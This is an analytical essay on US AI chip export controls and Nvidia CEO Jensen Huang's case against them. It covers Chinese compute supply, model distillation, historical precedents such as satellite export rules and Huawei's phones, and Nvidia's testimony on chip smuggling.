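
Huang's claim that the controls fail to slow Chinese AI assumes that they deprived Chinese labs of chips, but for years they did so only partly. Chinese companies could keep using chips they had bought before October 2022. For the next year, Nvidia could still sell them chips that did arithmetic almost as fast as the banned ones, and after that it sold them the H20 until April 2025.

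Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they were not allowed to buy. Hutong Research estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of these companies' AI computing power. Renting therefore gave them about 43% more computing power than they had at home.

Before the November rule, this loophole was growing quickly. The Institute for Progress projected that the compute available to Chinese companies through overseas data centres would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, as Kok and colleagues report. That increase would be twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

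Smuggling adds an uncertain amount of computing power. If one million H100-equivalents are 30% of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million, and every 100,000 smuggled H100s would add about 3%. Smuggled memory probably adds less. The Huawei chips that Epoch AI thinks this memory made possible in 2026 come to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 1% of the total.

Chinese labs also got help from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the computation needed to find good answers from scratch. 祁 reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 accounts, to teams connected with the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies have not confirmed the details. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents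 and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters describes the practice as partly a way to offset the chip controls.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. A model that owes part of its ability to rented Nvidia chips and part to Claude's answers is weak evidence that Chinese labs can do without American technology. It is also some evidence that the chip controls work better when US companies protect their models.

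### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Huang argued to Patel that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms. He said that improvements in transistors add only about 25% a year, while computer science can make a program ten times as efficient. He gave two examples that Chinese labs use heavily, mixture-of-experts models and forms of attention that need less computation. In his view, researchers who are short of chips respond by inventing better algorithms.

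DeepSeek's record supports much of this. DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, using about a sixth as much training computation. DeepSeek's models are also cheap to run. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability and price, and V4 cost less on five of seven tests. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

But researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. As scaling01 points out, they have to test each new design in a series of experiments, and every experiment uses compute. A lab with more chips can test more ideas and test them on larger models, where some promising ideas stop working.

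Better algorithms also don't replace chips in the way Huang's argument needs. They multiply what each chip can do, so the lab with more chips gains more from the same improvement. A simple way to combine the two is:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a US lab has 100 units of physical compute and doubles its efficiency in a year. Without the controls, a Chinese lab would have 50 units and also double its efficiency. With them, it has only 20 units, but the shortage leads it to triple its efficiency.

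| Case | China's effective compute | US effective compute | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 × 2 = 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 6 months |
| Controls | 20 × 3 = 60 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 10 months |
| Controls, and the US lab copies the new methods | 20 × 3 = 60 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 14 months |

The lag is the time the US lab took to grow from China's level of effective compute to its own. In years, it equals ln(US ÷ China) ÷ ln(g), where g is the factor by which US effective compute grows each year, assumed here to be 4.

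In this example, the shortage makes the Chinese lab more inventive but still leaves it four months further behind than it would otherwise be. To offset the shortage fully, the lab would have to raise its efficiency fivefold instead of threefold. An observer who saw only its clever algorithms and its ten-month lag might conclude that the controls had failed.

A large difference in compute can produce a modest lag when algorithms improve quickly. In the same example, if faster algorithmic progress everywhere made US effective compute grow 12-fold a year instead of fourfold, the Chinese lab would be three months behind without the controls and six months behind with them. Each month of delay would, however, cover more progress.

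The last row of the table is realistic because Chinese labs publish many of their methods. 祁 writes that US companies have been absorbing Chinese advances in efficiency, and that some models from OpenAI and Google now compete on both ability and price. US companies responded quickly in July. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task in its index, and that within about a week three American models were available at $0.21 to $0.31.

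It is hard to say how much of Chinese labs' efficiency comes from the shortage of chips. American labs also call compute their main bottleneck, as Patel pointed out, so they have strong reasons to economise too. DeepSeek might therefore have made some of the same savings without the controls.

Huang conceded to Patel that the United States would be further ahead if the rest of the world had no compute at all, but called that unrealistic. His view that China already has enough compute assumes that more makes little difference beyond some level. The large training runs of US labs count against this, since those labs wouldn't pay for them if a fraction of the chips would do.

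### What do Chinese companies say?

Chinese developers say they need more chips. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its greatest constraint, most recently in the technical paper it published with its V3.2 model in December 2025. McGuire supports the controls and so has a reason to stress such statements, but DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in a paper presenting a new model. The admission is also hard to reconcile with Huang's view that China has plenty of compute, unless he means only enough for the dangerous abilities that Patel had in mind.

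Two Chinese companies responded to the November rule on overseas data centres with more specific warnings. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to advanced computing could lengthen development of a future version of Hunyuan, the company's AI model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, as Kok and colleagues report. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

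Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. With the 12-month gap, Moonshot's customers would be using models three months older on average, even if each new model were as close to the US leaders at its release as before.

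These forecasts may be exaggerated, because the companies making them want the rule relaxed or want to prepare investors for bad news. But other businesses have already acted on the rule. Bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank. Ho expects Chinese labs to release and improve models much more slowly, and expects the effect to grow over the coming months.

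Domestic chips can't quickly fill the gap. Ho says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. If the compute Chinese companies have at home doubled in 2027, it would rise from about 2.3 million to 4.7 million H100-equivalents. The overseas supply that the Institute for Progress had projected would have brought their total to 7.5 million. A rule that cut off all of that supply would leave them with more compute than today but over a third less than they could otherwise have expected. The actual loss should be smaller, since some data centres may obtain licences and others may escape notice.

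None of this can explain the gap that Artificial Analysis measured in December, because developers trained those models before the rule took effect. The rule's effect on models should become visible during 2027. Four months before the rule, scaling01 forecast with 90% confidence that a Chinese model would first match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. That forecast gives a rough baseline, and a later match would suggest that something had slowed Chinese labs.

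The cause would still be uncertain, since US companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time. Comparing Chinese labs with each other could help identify it. Ho thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax have to rent. A crackdown on distillation should hurt both groups. If the start-ups fall behind while the large companies keep up, the shortage of chips is the more likely explanation.

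## Have export controls built up foreign rivals in other industries?

Export controls have strengthened foreign rivals before, most clearly in commercial satellites. But the satellite rules covered buyers worldwide, and European companies already made good satellites. The chip controls mainly affect Chinese buyers, whose main alternative to Nvidia, Huawei, can't make enough chips. In other industries, controls have tended to hurt the Chinese companies they target and help the domestic suppliers that replace American ones, and Huawei is both a target and a replacement supplier.

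### Do Chinese buyers find other suppliers?

Much of the research concerns the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) links 92 Chinese companies on this and two related lists to 358 US suppliers. Over the three years before and after a listing, it compares affected suppliers with US firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to other Chinese customers.

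In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, a supplier's share price fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements could explain. The 156 suppliers in this part of the study lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Within three years, they had not made up the lost sales with new customers at home or in allied countries, whereas Nvidia had no trouble finding other buyers.

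The Chinese companies replaced their lost partners more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. This is the substitution Huang warns about. But Crosignani and colleagues counted relationships, so a company that swapped an excellent American component for a mediocre local one would count as having fully replaced its lost supplier.

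The replacements may often have fallen short. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) followed 149 companies on the Entity List in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. They found no significant effect on solvency, but could study only companies that kept reporting for at least three years. The companies averaged about 640 employees before listing, so the figures are a poor guide to the effect on a company as large as Huawei.

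### Do controls make Chinese companies more inventive?

The answer depends on whether a company is a target of the controls or a supplier of the restricted goods. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US supply.

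Two other studies compared companies on the Entity List with similar companies not on it. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) looked at patents, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) looked at research spending.

| Study | Chinese companies studied | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of restricted goods | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41%, sales down 3% |
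| Liu and colleagues | Domestic suppliers of restricted goods | Patent applications in related fields up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the Entity List | No significant change in research spending; total assets down |

The 361% increase came from a low base. For every hundred suppliers, there had been about two patent applications a year, and the increase added about seven. The 49% rise in research spending is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, though the increase in patents remained.

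Some earlier studies by other researchers had more favourable results, finding that companies on the Entity List spent more on research relative to their assets. Hayakawa and Yang explain that this ratio can rise simply because a company's assets shrink.

Cao and colleagues found that the entire decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with US inventors, and that the strongest innovators lost less. They also found a modest rise in patents in upstream fields, whose technology the sanctioned fields build on. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report a similar split in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. Sanctioned companies and those that build on their technology became less profitable, while upstream companies became more productive and did more original research.

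Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019. Since October 2022, export controls have also limited its Chinese customers' imports of advanced AI chips, which Huawei supplies. These studies suggest that the Entity List holds Huawei back, while the chip controls encourage it. That supports Huang's case against the chip controls in particular, although a patent application doesn't show that Huawei can produce a chip in volume.

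### What happened to American satellites?

In 1998 Congress reclassified commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. From March 1999, US manufacturers needed State Department approval to export them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even to allies. Their orders fell almost at once. Mowry (2000) reported in *Common Ground* that US manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but 38% in the first seven months of 2000.

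European companies already knew how to build satellites, a skill they could not have learned in a year, so customers could switch to them immediately. The number of orders was also small. According to TerraDaily, Californian manufacturers announced 13 orders in 2000 and their European competitors 16, so the Californians would have been ahead if three orders had gone the other way.

The loss lasted, however. One study discussed in CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* put the US share of satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%. Figures from an aerospace trade association, cited by Issue Number One, show the steepest fall, from 75% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The estimates differ partly because some count orders and others count sales. The trade association also wanted looser rules, so it had reason to prefer the largest fall.

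Foreign manufacturers also began to avoid American parts. They advertised satellites and components as "ITAR-free", meaning buyers would not need US government permission. The satellite engineer Rick Fleeter argued in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that if the United States had been a more open supplier, nobody abroad would have developed their own radios or star trackers, which measure a satellite's orientation. The Space Review reports that after the change, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to US export rules and chose European ones instead.

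It is less clear how much of the decline the rules caused. The Space Review calls them a significant part of the explanation but not all of it. TerraDaily also cites stronger European competition, and Satellite Today (2008) blames American companies' decisions to move work abroad. Worldwide revenue from building satellites was falling too. The speed of the first drop and the marketing of ITAR-free products are good evidence that the rules contributed, but they don't show that the rules caused the whole loss of 20 to 50 percentage points.

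William Reinsch, who ran BIS's predecessor when the law changed, said in Satellite Today's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), "This is market share that is permanently lost." Yet an American company, SpaceX, has made the United States dominant again by changing the technology, and it now builds more satellites than anyone else. Most of them are small ones for its own internet service, so it did not win back the old customers.

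The satellite rules were more like a worldwide ban on Nvidia's exports than like the chip controls. They drove away customers in friendly countries, who gave European manufacturers a large market. Washington came closer to repeating this with the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme it has now mostly withdrawn. The new licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, are a smaller step in the same direction.

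### How did Huawei's phones recover?

Huawei was briefly the world's largest smartphone manufacturer in 2020. By then it had already lost Google's services because of its listing, and later that year it lost TSMC, which made its processors. It sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. In 2021 revenue at its consumer business, mainly phones, fell by about half, partly because of the Honor sale.

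At the end of August 2023 Huawei returned to the premium end of the Chinese market with the Mate 60 Pro, and in early 2024 it regained first place in Chinese smartphone sales. SMIC had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process, which US officials had hoped to keep out of its reach. Apple had first sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor in 2018, so the sanctions left Huawei about five years behind in manufacturing but did not keep it out of the market.

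Huawei could afford to keep raising its research budget after the sanctions. According to figures from Hayakawa and Yang, the budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year. But it had grown faster before the sanctions, by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. The sanctions gave Huawei's engineers new problems to solve, such as how to replace Google's software, but they didn't obviously make research spending grow faster.

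It is easier to make a comeback in phones than in AI chips. A phone's processor is small, so SMIC can make it with fewer defects, and many buyers don't notice if it is a few years behind. A company training an AI model notices immediately, because it needs twice as many chips if each one is half as fast. Huawei also recovered while Apple was selling freely in China, so it did not need protection from its main American competitor.

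### Do telecoms, Tesla and Apple support Huang?

Huang warned Patel that the United States could lose its AI chip industry as it had lost its telecommunications equipment industry. Export controls did not cause that earlier loss. Lucent, the largest US manufacturer, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Huawei became the world's largest telecommunications equipment manufacturer in 2012, seven years before BIS put it on the Entity List. Western companies had been selling telephone equipment in China since the 1980s, and Huawei grew while competing with them.

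The comparison supports Huang's view that a lost industry is hard to recover. American phone companies now buy most of their mobile network equipment from Sweden's Ericsson, Finland's Nokia and South Korea's Samsung. But the comparison is poor evidence that selling in China would prevent such a loss.

Patel's counterexamples, Tesla and Apple, suggest that selling in China does not stop Chinese rivals from growing. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai in 2019, yet China's BYD sold more battery-electric cars worldwide in 2025. Chinese brands sell most of the phones in China despite the iPhone's success. Tesla and Apple may have helped their competitors by training Chinese suppliers and engineers. Nvidia would do less of this training because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan.

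Access to the Chinese market may still have helped American companies slow their rivals, since BYD might have grown even faster without Tesla. Tesla and Apple also earned large profits in China while their rivals improved.

Older kinds of chip offer a closer comparison to AI chips because the industry and the government are the same. US controls largely did not cover these older chips, yet CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the global total. Beijing was therefore willing to build up an industry that Washington had not restricted, which is evidence that it would eventually have tried to replace Nvidia even without export controls. However, CSIS also reports that some Chinese buyers switched to local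 chips as a precaution against future controls, so the controls may explain part of the growth.

### When does a rival emerge?

Rivals gain most from export controls when customers can buy elsewhere, manufacturers can buy the tools they need, governments support them, and the technology changes slowly enough for them to catch up. AI chips meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Satellites after 1999 | Huawei's phones after 2019 | AI chips since 2022 |
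|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Good European satellites | Few advanced processors at first | Mainly Chinese chips, in short supply |
| Manufacturing tools | Available | Older machines available | Older machines available, but too little advanced memory |
| State support | Substantial | Strong | Strong |
| Technical change | Slow | Fast, but older processors are good enough | Very fast, and older chips are a serious handicap |

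No foreign company has replaced Nvidia in China the way European manufacturers replaced American ones in satellites. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, examined exports to China after US restrictions between 2020 and 2023. US chip exports fell by 21%. Chip exports from other countries rose at first, then fell below their expected level after about eight months. Those countries may have followed US rules, or Chinese buyers may have stocked up early. Either way, China has to rely mainly on its own manufacturers.

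*Manufacturing tools.* China had much more success buying chipmaking machines. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the US measures raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips thus put more money into making their own. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, expect China's several hundred older lithography machines to be able to print millions of high-end dies this year. They want the United States and its allies to restrict sales and servicing of such machines. If they are right, the chip controls could build up a serious rival once Huawei's memory shortage ends.

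Beijing had been funding its chip industry since 2014, and sanctions seem to attract more money. Hayakawa and Yang found that government support rose for the companies under the strictest licensing policy. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore survive losses that would ruin a private company elsewhere. State support is at least as favourable to a new rival in AI chips as it was in satellites.

A European company that learned to make a star tracker could sell it for years, but Huawei has to compete with a new generation of Nvidia chips almost every year, and for now it is falling further behind. Keeping Nvidia out of China spares Huawei that competition there, but not abroad, where customers can choose. If AI developers came to need less computing power, or if Nvidia's progress slowed, Huawei's chips could succeed by being good enough, as its phones did.

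## How much should Nvidia's commercial stake count against its argument?

Nvidia would probably gain more than any other American company if Washington lifted the chip controls. That is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The stake matters most for claims about Nvidia's own customers and chips, which outsiders can hardly verify and on which Nvidia has a poor record. It matters much less for claims about Huawei's output or Chinese models, which other people have measured.

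### When does an interest matter?

Huang's case contains both arguments and testimony. Readers can assess the arguments by checking their premises and logic, regardless of who makes them. The testimony requires them to take Huang's word for something, so they also need to consider what he knows and what he stands to gain.

A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it anyway. In terms of odds:

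odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A company's admission that hurts its own interests is much stronger evidence than a denial that helps them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip company would deny smuggling 95% of the time if there were none and 80% of the time if there were some. A listener who began at 50% should be only 54% sure that there was no smuggling after a denial, but 80% sure that there was some after an admission.

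| Nvidia's claim | Who can check it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 ban cost it billions of dollars | Auditors, regulators, investors | Right, though it wrote off $4.5 billion, not $5.5 billion |
| Huawei is a formidable rival | Outside analysts | Right about the number of chips, but their total computing power is small |
| Chinese models are close behind | Anyone who can run them | Right about the gap, which doesn't show that the controls failed |
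| Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market | Mainly Nvidia | Huang gave no year or measure when he repeated it in 2026 |
| There is no evidence of diversion to China | Mainly Nvidia, server manufacturers and governments | Huang now accepts that smuggling occurs |
| China's military is unlikely to depend on US chips | Mainly governments | Huang says he is unfamiliar with military uses |
| Chinese chips will spread around the world | Nobody yet | A forecast |

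The claim that the controls backfire depends mostly on Huawei's growth and on developers' choice of software, which outsiders can study. A critic who ignored everything that rests on Nvidia's word would still have to answer most of the argument. Forecasts are harder to judge, because an executive who has spent three decades building a company may sincerely overestimate how much the country needs it.

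### Where do Nvidia's interests and the country's diverge?

Nvidia's stake includes the H20 sales it missed, about $32 billion by October 2026, and the future of CUDA. In the Stratechery interview, Huang agreed with Thompson that a Chinese alternative is the real long-run threat to CUDA. Nvidia's interest in protecting CUDA is close to the government's secondary aim of spreading US technology.

Nvidia's interests conflict with those of the United States over who gets compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, and Nvidia can supply ten more. If an American company buys them, the US lead rises from 5 to 1 to 5.5 to 1. If a Chinese company buys them, the lead falls to 3.3 to 1. Nvidia earns the same from either sale if the price is the same. Without the 25% tariff, it would probably earn more by selling to the Chinese company.

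Huang's view of which chips China should get also fits Nvidia's interest. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he told senators older generations of US technology should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it. The index in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists an answer that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. Blackwell is far more powerful than the H200, but with Rubin arriving, it is becoming an older generation too. Releasing each generation once the next is ready would give Nvidia a second market for every design and keep raising the computing power China could buy. His argument also implies this policy, since a stronger chip does more to hold Huawei back.

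Nvidia has also represented its Chinese customers in Washington. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, combined their edits, and presented their position on a call with US agencies. Kessler had asked for his help, and regulators often consult companies about whether a rule is workable, but these conditions were meant to restrain the companies that edited them.

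The customers also wanted Nvidia to use two intermediaries that reports had linked to smuggling. When members of Congress raised those reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters a great deal for a policy with a military aim, but little to a seller, who gets the same payment whether a chip ends up with an online shop or a military laboratory.

The officials who approve sales may not be neutral either. The Treasury now collects a quarter of the price of each H200. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, alleged that President Trump still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock.

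### Did Nvidia tell investors and regulators the same story?

Nvidia benefits in Washington if Huawei looks strong, but investors prefer a company with weak rivals. Nvidia also risks lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors about its business.

| Subject | In the policy debate | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | "Formidable", and China can make the chips itself | Growing competition in China helped explain missing H20 orders |
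| Chinese demand | A market of $50 billion a year | Forecasts with no data-centre computing revenue from China, and sales restricted by Beijing |
| Supply | America should get the best chips first, and more of them | Supply constraints, and $390 billion committed to suppliers |

Nvidia told both investors and Washington that it faced real competition in China, which makes the claim more credible than if it had told only Washington. The statements to investors aren't perfect evidence, because Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, also had to explain to them why the H20 orders never came. Competition in China also doesn't mean that Huawei can replace everything Nvidia would sell there.

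The accounts of demand differ more. In November 2025 Huang was still citing a $50 billion Chinese market, while Nvidia's forecasts assumed it would sell nothing there. Both can be true, since the $50 billion covers every company's sales. But a legislator who heard only that figure could easily think that only US rules kept Nvidia from selling in China, while investors learned that Beijing was also an obstacle. In April 2026, when Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that only a loser would assume China was lost, Nvidia was finishing a quarter in which it shipped no Hopper chips there.

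Huang's principle that Americans should come first matters most when chips are scarce, as Nvidia has told investors they are. The January rule bans delaying US orders, so officials don't have to rely on Nvidia's goodwill.

Nvidia's statements to regulators raise a separate question about how much it knew. Warren asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk that China's military would get its chips. Huang answered that Nvidia had argued the military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). China's military could benefit from the chips without depending on them, so his answer leaves out much of the risk.

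Two days earlier, Huang had told House members that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he used to say he was certain China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. Others at Nvidia may know more than he does, but his own assurances on this subject deserve almost no weight, even if he is perfectly honest.

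### What did Nvidia say about smuggling?

In 2025, while not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026, House members asked him under oath whether he stood by such remarks. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not answer the question directly. Representative Greg Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026).

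Huang was plainer in public on 3 December, when he told Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

Huang blamed a long supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies, and he said chips can leak out along the way. He told Senator Andy Kim that the final users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem. Even if every diverted chip leaked out that way, Nvidia would have had little commercial reason to look for it, because it is paid before the chip is diverted. Teter testified that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up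 to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

The admission gives some support to Huang's argument, because leaky controls do less to slow Chinese AI. But leaks can also be a reason to improve enforcement, and policymakers had less reason to do that while they believed Nvidia's denials.

Nvidia is now making its claims about diversion easier to check. It has developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips, though Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it. According to Huang's written statement, the company has also appointed its first chief compliance officer and created a board committee on export controls. If Nvidia gives BIS the location data, BIS will be able to check the company's next assurance about diversion against that data.

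### Did Huang lie?

In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Warren accuses Huang of lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators. She says he dismissed worries about China's military while Nvidia sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including some to military companies. According to Warren, he also denied there was any evidence of smuggling after the New York Times had reported it on its front page. She says he claimed to have counted every chip owned by Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, but those chips are now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. She calls the lies part of a "deliberate strategy" to make billions of dollars from front companies for China.

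Huang replied that "it was not a lie" and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In another exchange he said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

His defence is narrower than his original claim. He had said there was no evidence of *any* diversion, and a sincere belief about one customer can't justify that. In his written statement, he says he believes Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them, which could be true even if many customers were diverting chips and Nvidia had not looked closely.

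The evidence about what Huang knew is mixed. Senator Mike Rounds asked him why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Two days earlier, he had told the House that he did not recall or know why the sales stopped, though he may have refreshed his memory in between. Teter said he gave his own order to block the sales in October 2025, which may have been a later step. Huang's general denial of smuggling is easier to defend if he made it before those inspections.

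Bloomberg reviewed Chinese loan filings that place restricted Blackwell servers at a Shanghai site tied to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. It found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had moved them there, according to Raw Story's *Fireworks erupt at the top of Trump-backed CEO's hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), and these could help settle what the company knew.

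Huang may also have had a personal motive concerning Megaspeed. He had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. When members of Congress asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

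Huang's 2025 denial was wrong, but it remains unproven that he knew it was. Whether he knowingly misled people or was confident about something his company had not established, officials need independent evidence about where Nvidia's chips go.

Senator Pete Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Disbelieving everything Huang says is too sweeping a rule for the policy debate. Mueller complains that coverage of the scandal assumes the controls are wise, and he is right that Huang's conduct can't show whether they are. Huawei's memory shortage, for example, doesn't depend on whether Huang denied smuggling.

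### Do supporters of the controls have interests too?

US AI labs gain when their Chinese rivals are short of chips, because they face less competition from cheap Chinese models and can buy some of the chips that China does not get. Anthropic has openly opposed Nvidia on the issue, and the two companies clashed over exports in May 2025, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Mueller argues that frontier labs want protection from foreign competitors and that their lobbying is obviously linked to the controls. Despite these commercial interests, both sides can have sincere fears, the labs about what a Chinese rival would do with more compute and Huang about Huawei.

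Few outsiders can see the company records behind Nvidia's statements about diversion, and the same is true of Anthropic's report that Chinese labs used thousands of accounts to copy its models' abilities. Anthropic's claim has better outside support so far. Reuters found evidence of the general practice in Chinese documents, though it did not confirm Anthropic's figures.

Some analysts who defend the controls helped make policy or have indirect ties to the industry. McGuire served on the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the chip controls. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These connections are a reason to check the analysts' estimates as carefully as Nvidia's, though they don't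 show that anyone distorted the figures.

Such a check does find an error that favours the controls. McGuire's median estimate and the Commerce Department's figure were both too low for 2025, though correcting them still leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia. Huawei, which has no wish to help defend US controls, also supports the conclusion that it is short of chips.

Companies that make chipmaking machines have a stake in which controls Washington chooses, because they keep their Chinese customers if it restricts chips but not machines. Thompson mentioned a theory in Washington that years of lobbying had won these companies better treatment. Huang replied that Nvidia had only "a handful" of people in the capital, while most companies its size had hundreds. Nvidia has had some influence since then, if Warren is right that Huang successfully lobbied to remove limits on chip exports from the 2025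 defence bill.

The politicians questioning Huang have aims of their own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican leaders want Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of 2026. They highlighted the 138 times he said "I do not recall" and the 122 times he said "I don't know". But they also released the transcript, so readers can check whether that emphasis is fair.

### Who agrees with Nvidia without selling chips?

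Thompson writes about technology companies and does not sell chips. He objects to restricting chips instead of chipmaking machines, partly because chips are much harder to track. Huang's admission about smuggling strengthens that point. Thompson also thinks the United States should win by innovating faster, and he calls trying to hold others back "un-American". His reasoning better supports moving the controls from chips to machines than dropping them. That change would suit Nvidia very well, since it could sell chips to China while Huawei struggled to make them.

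Mueller, an academic critic of the controls, argues that AI is mainly a civilian information technology, not a weapon, and that its development isn't a race because it has no finish line. Huang rejects these premises and told the Senate that America must win the global AI competition. Mueller also expects controls on compute to keep spreading to more of the digital economy, as they did with the November rule on overseas data centres.

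He compares the chip controls with US limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s. The government backed down, and in his view the internet became more secure and US companies came to lead the market for digital certificates. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because anyone can copy an encryption program, whereas making an advanced chip takes scarce machines and memory. It better supports the point that officials can overestimate the danger of a technology that turns out to be mostly useful.

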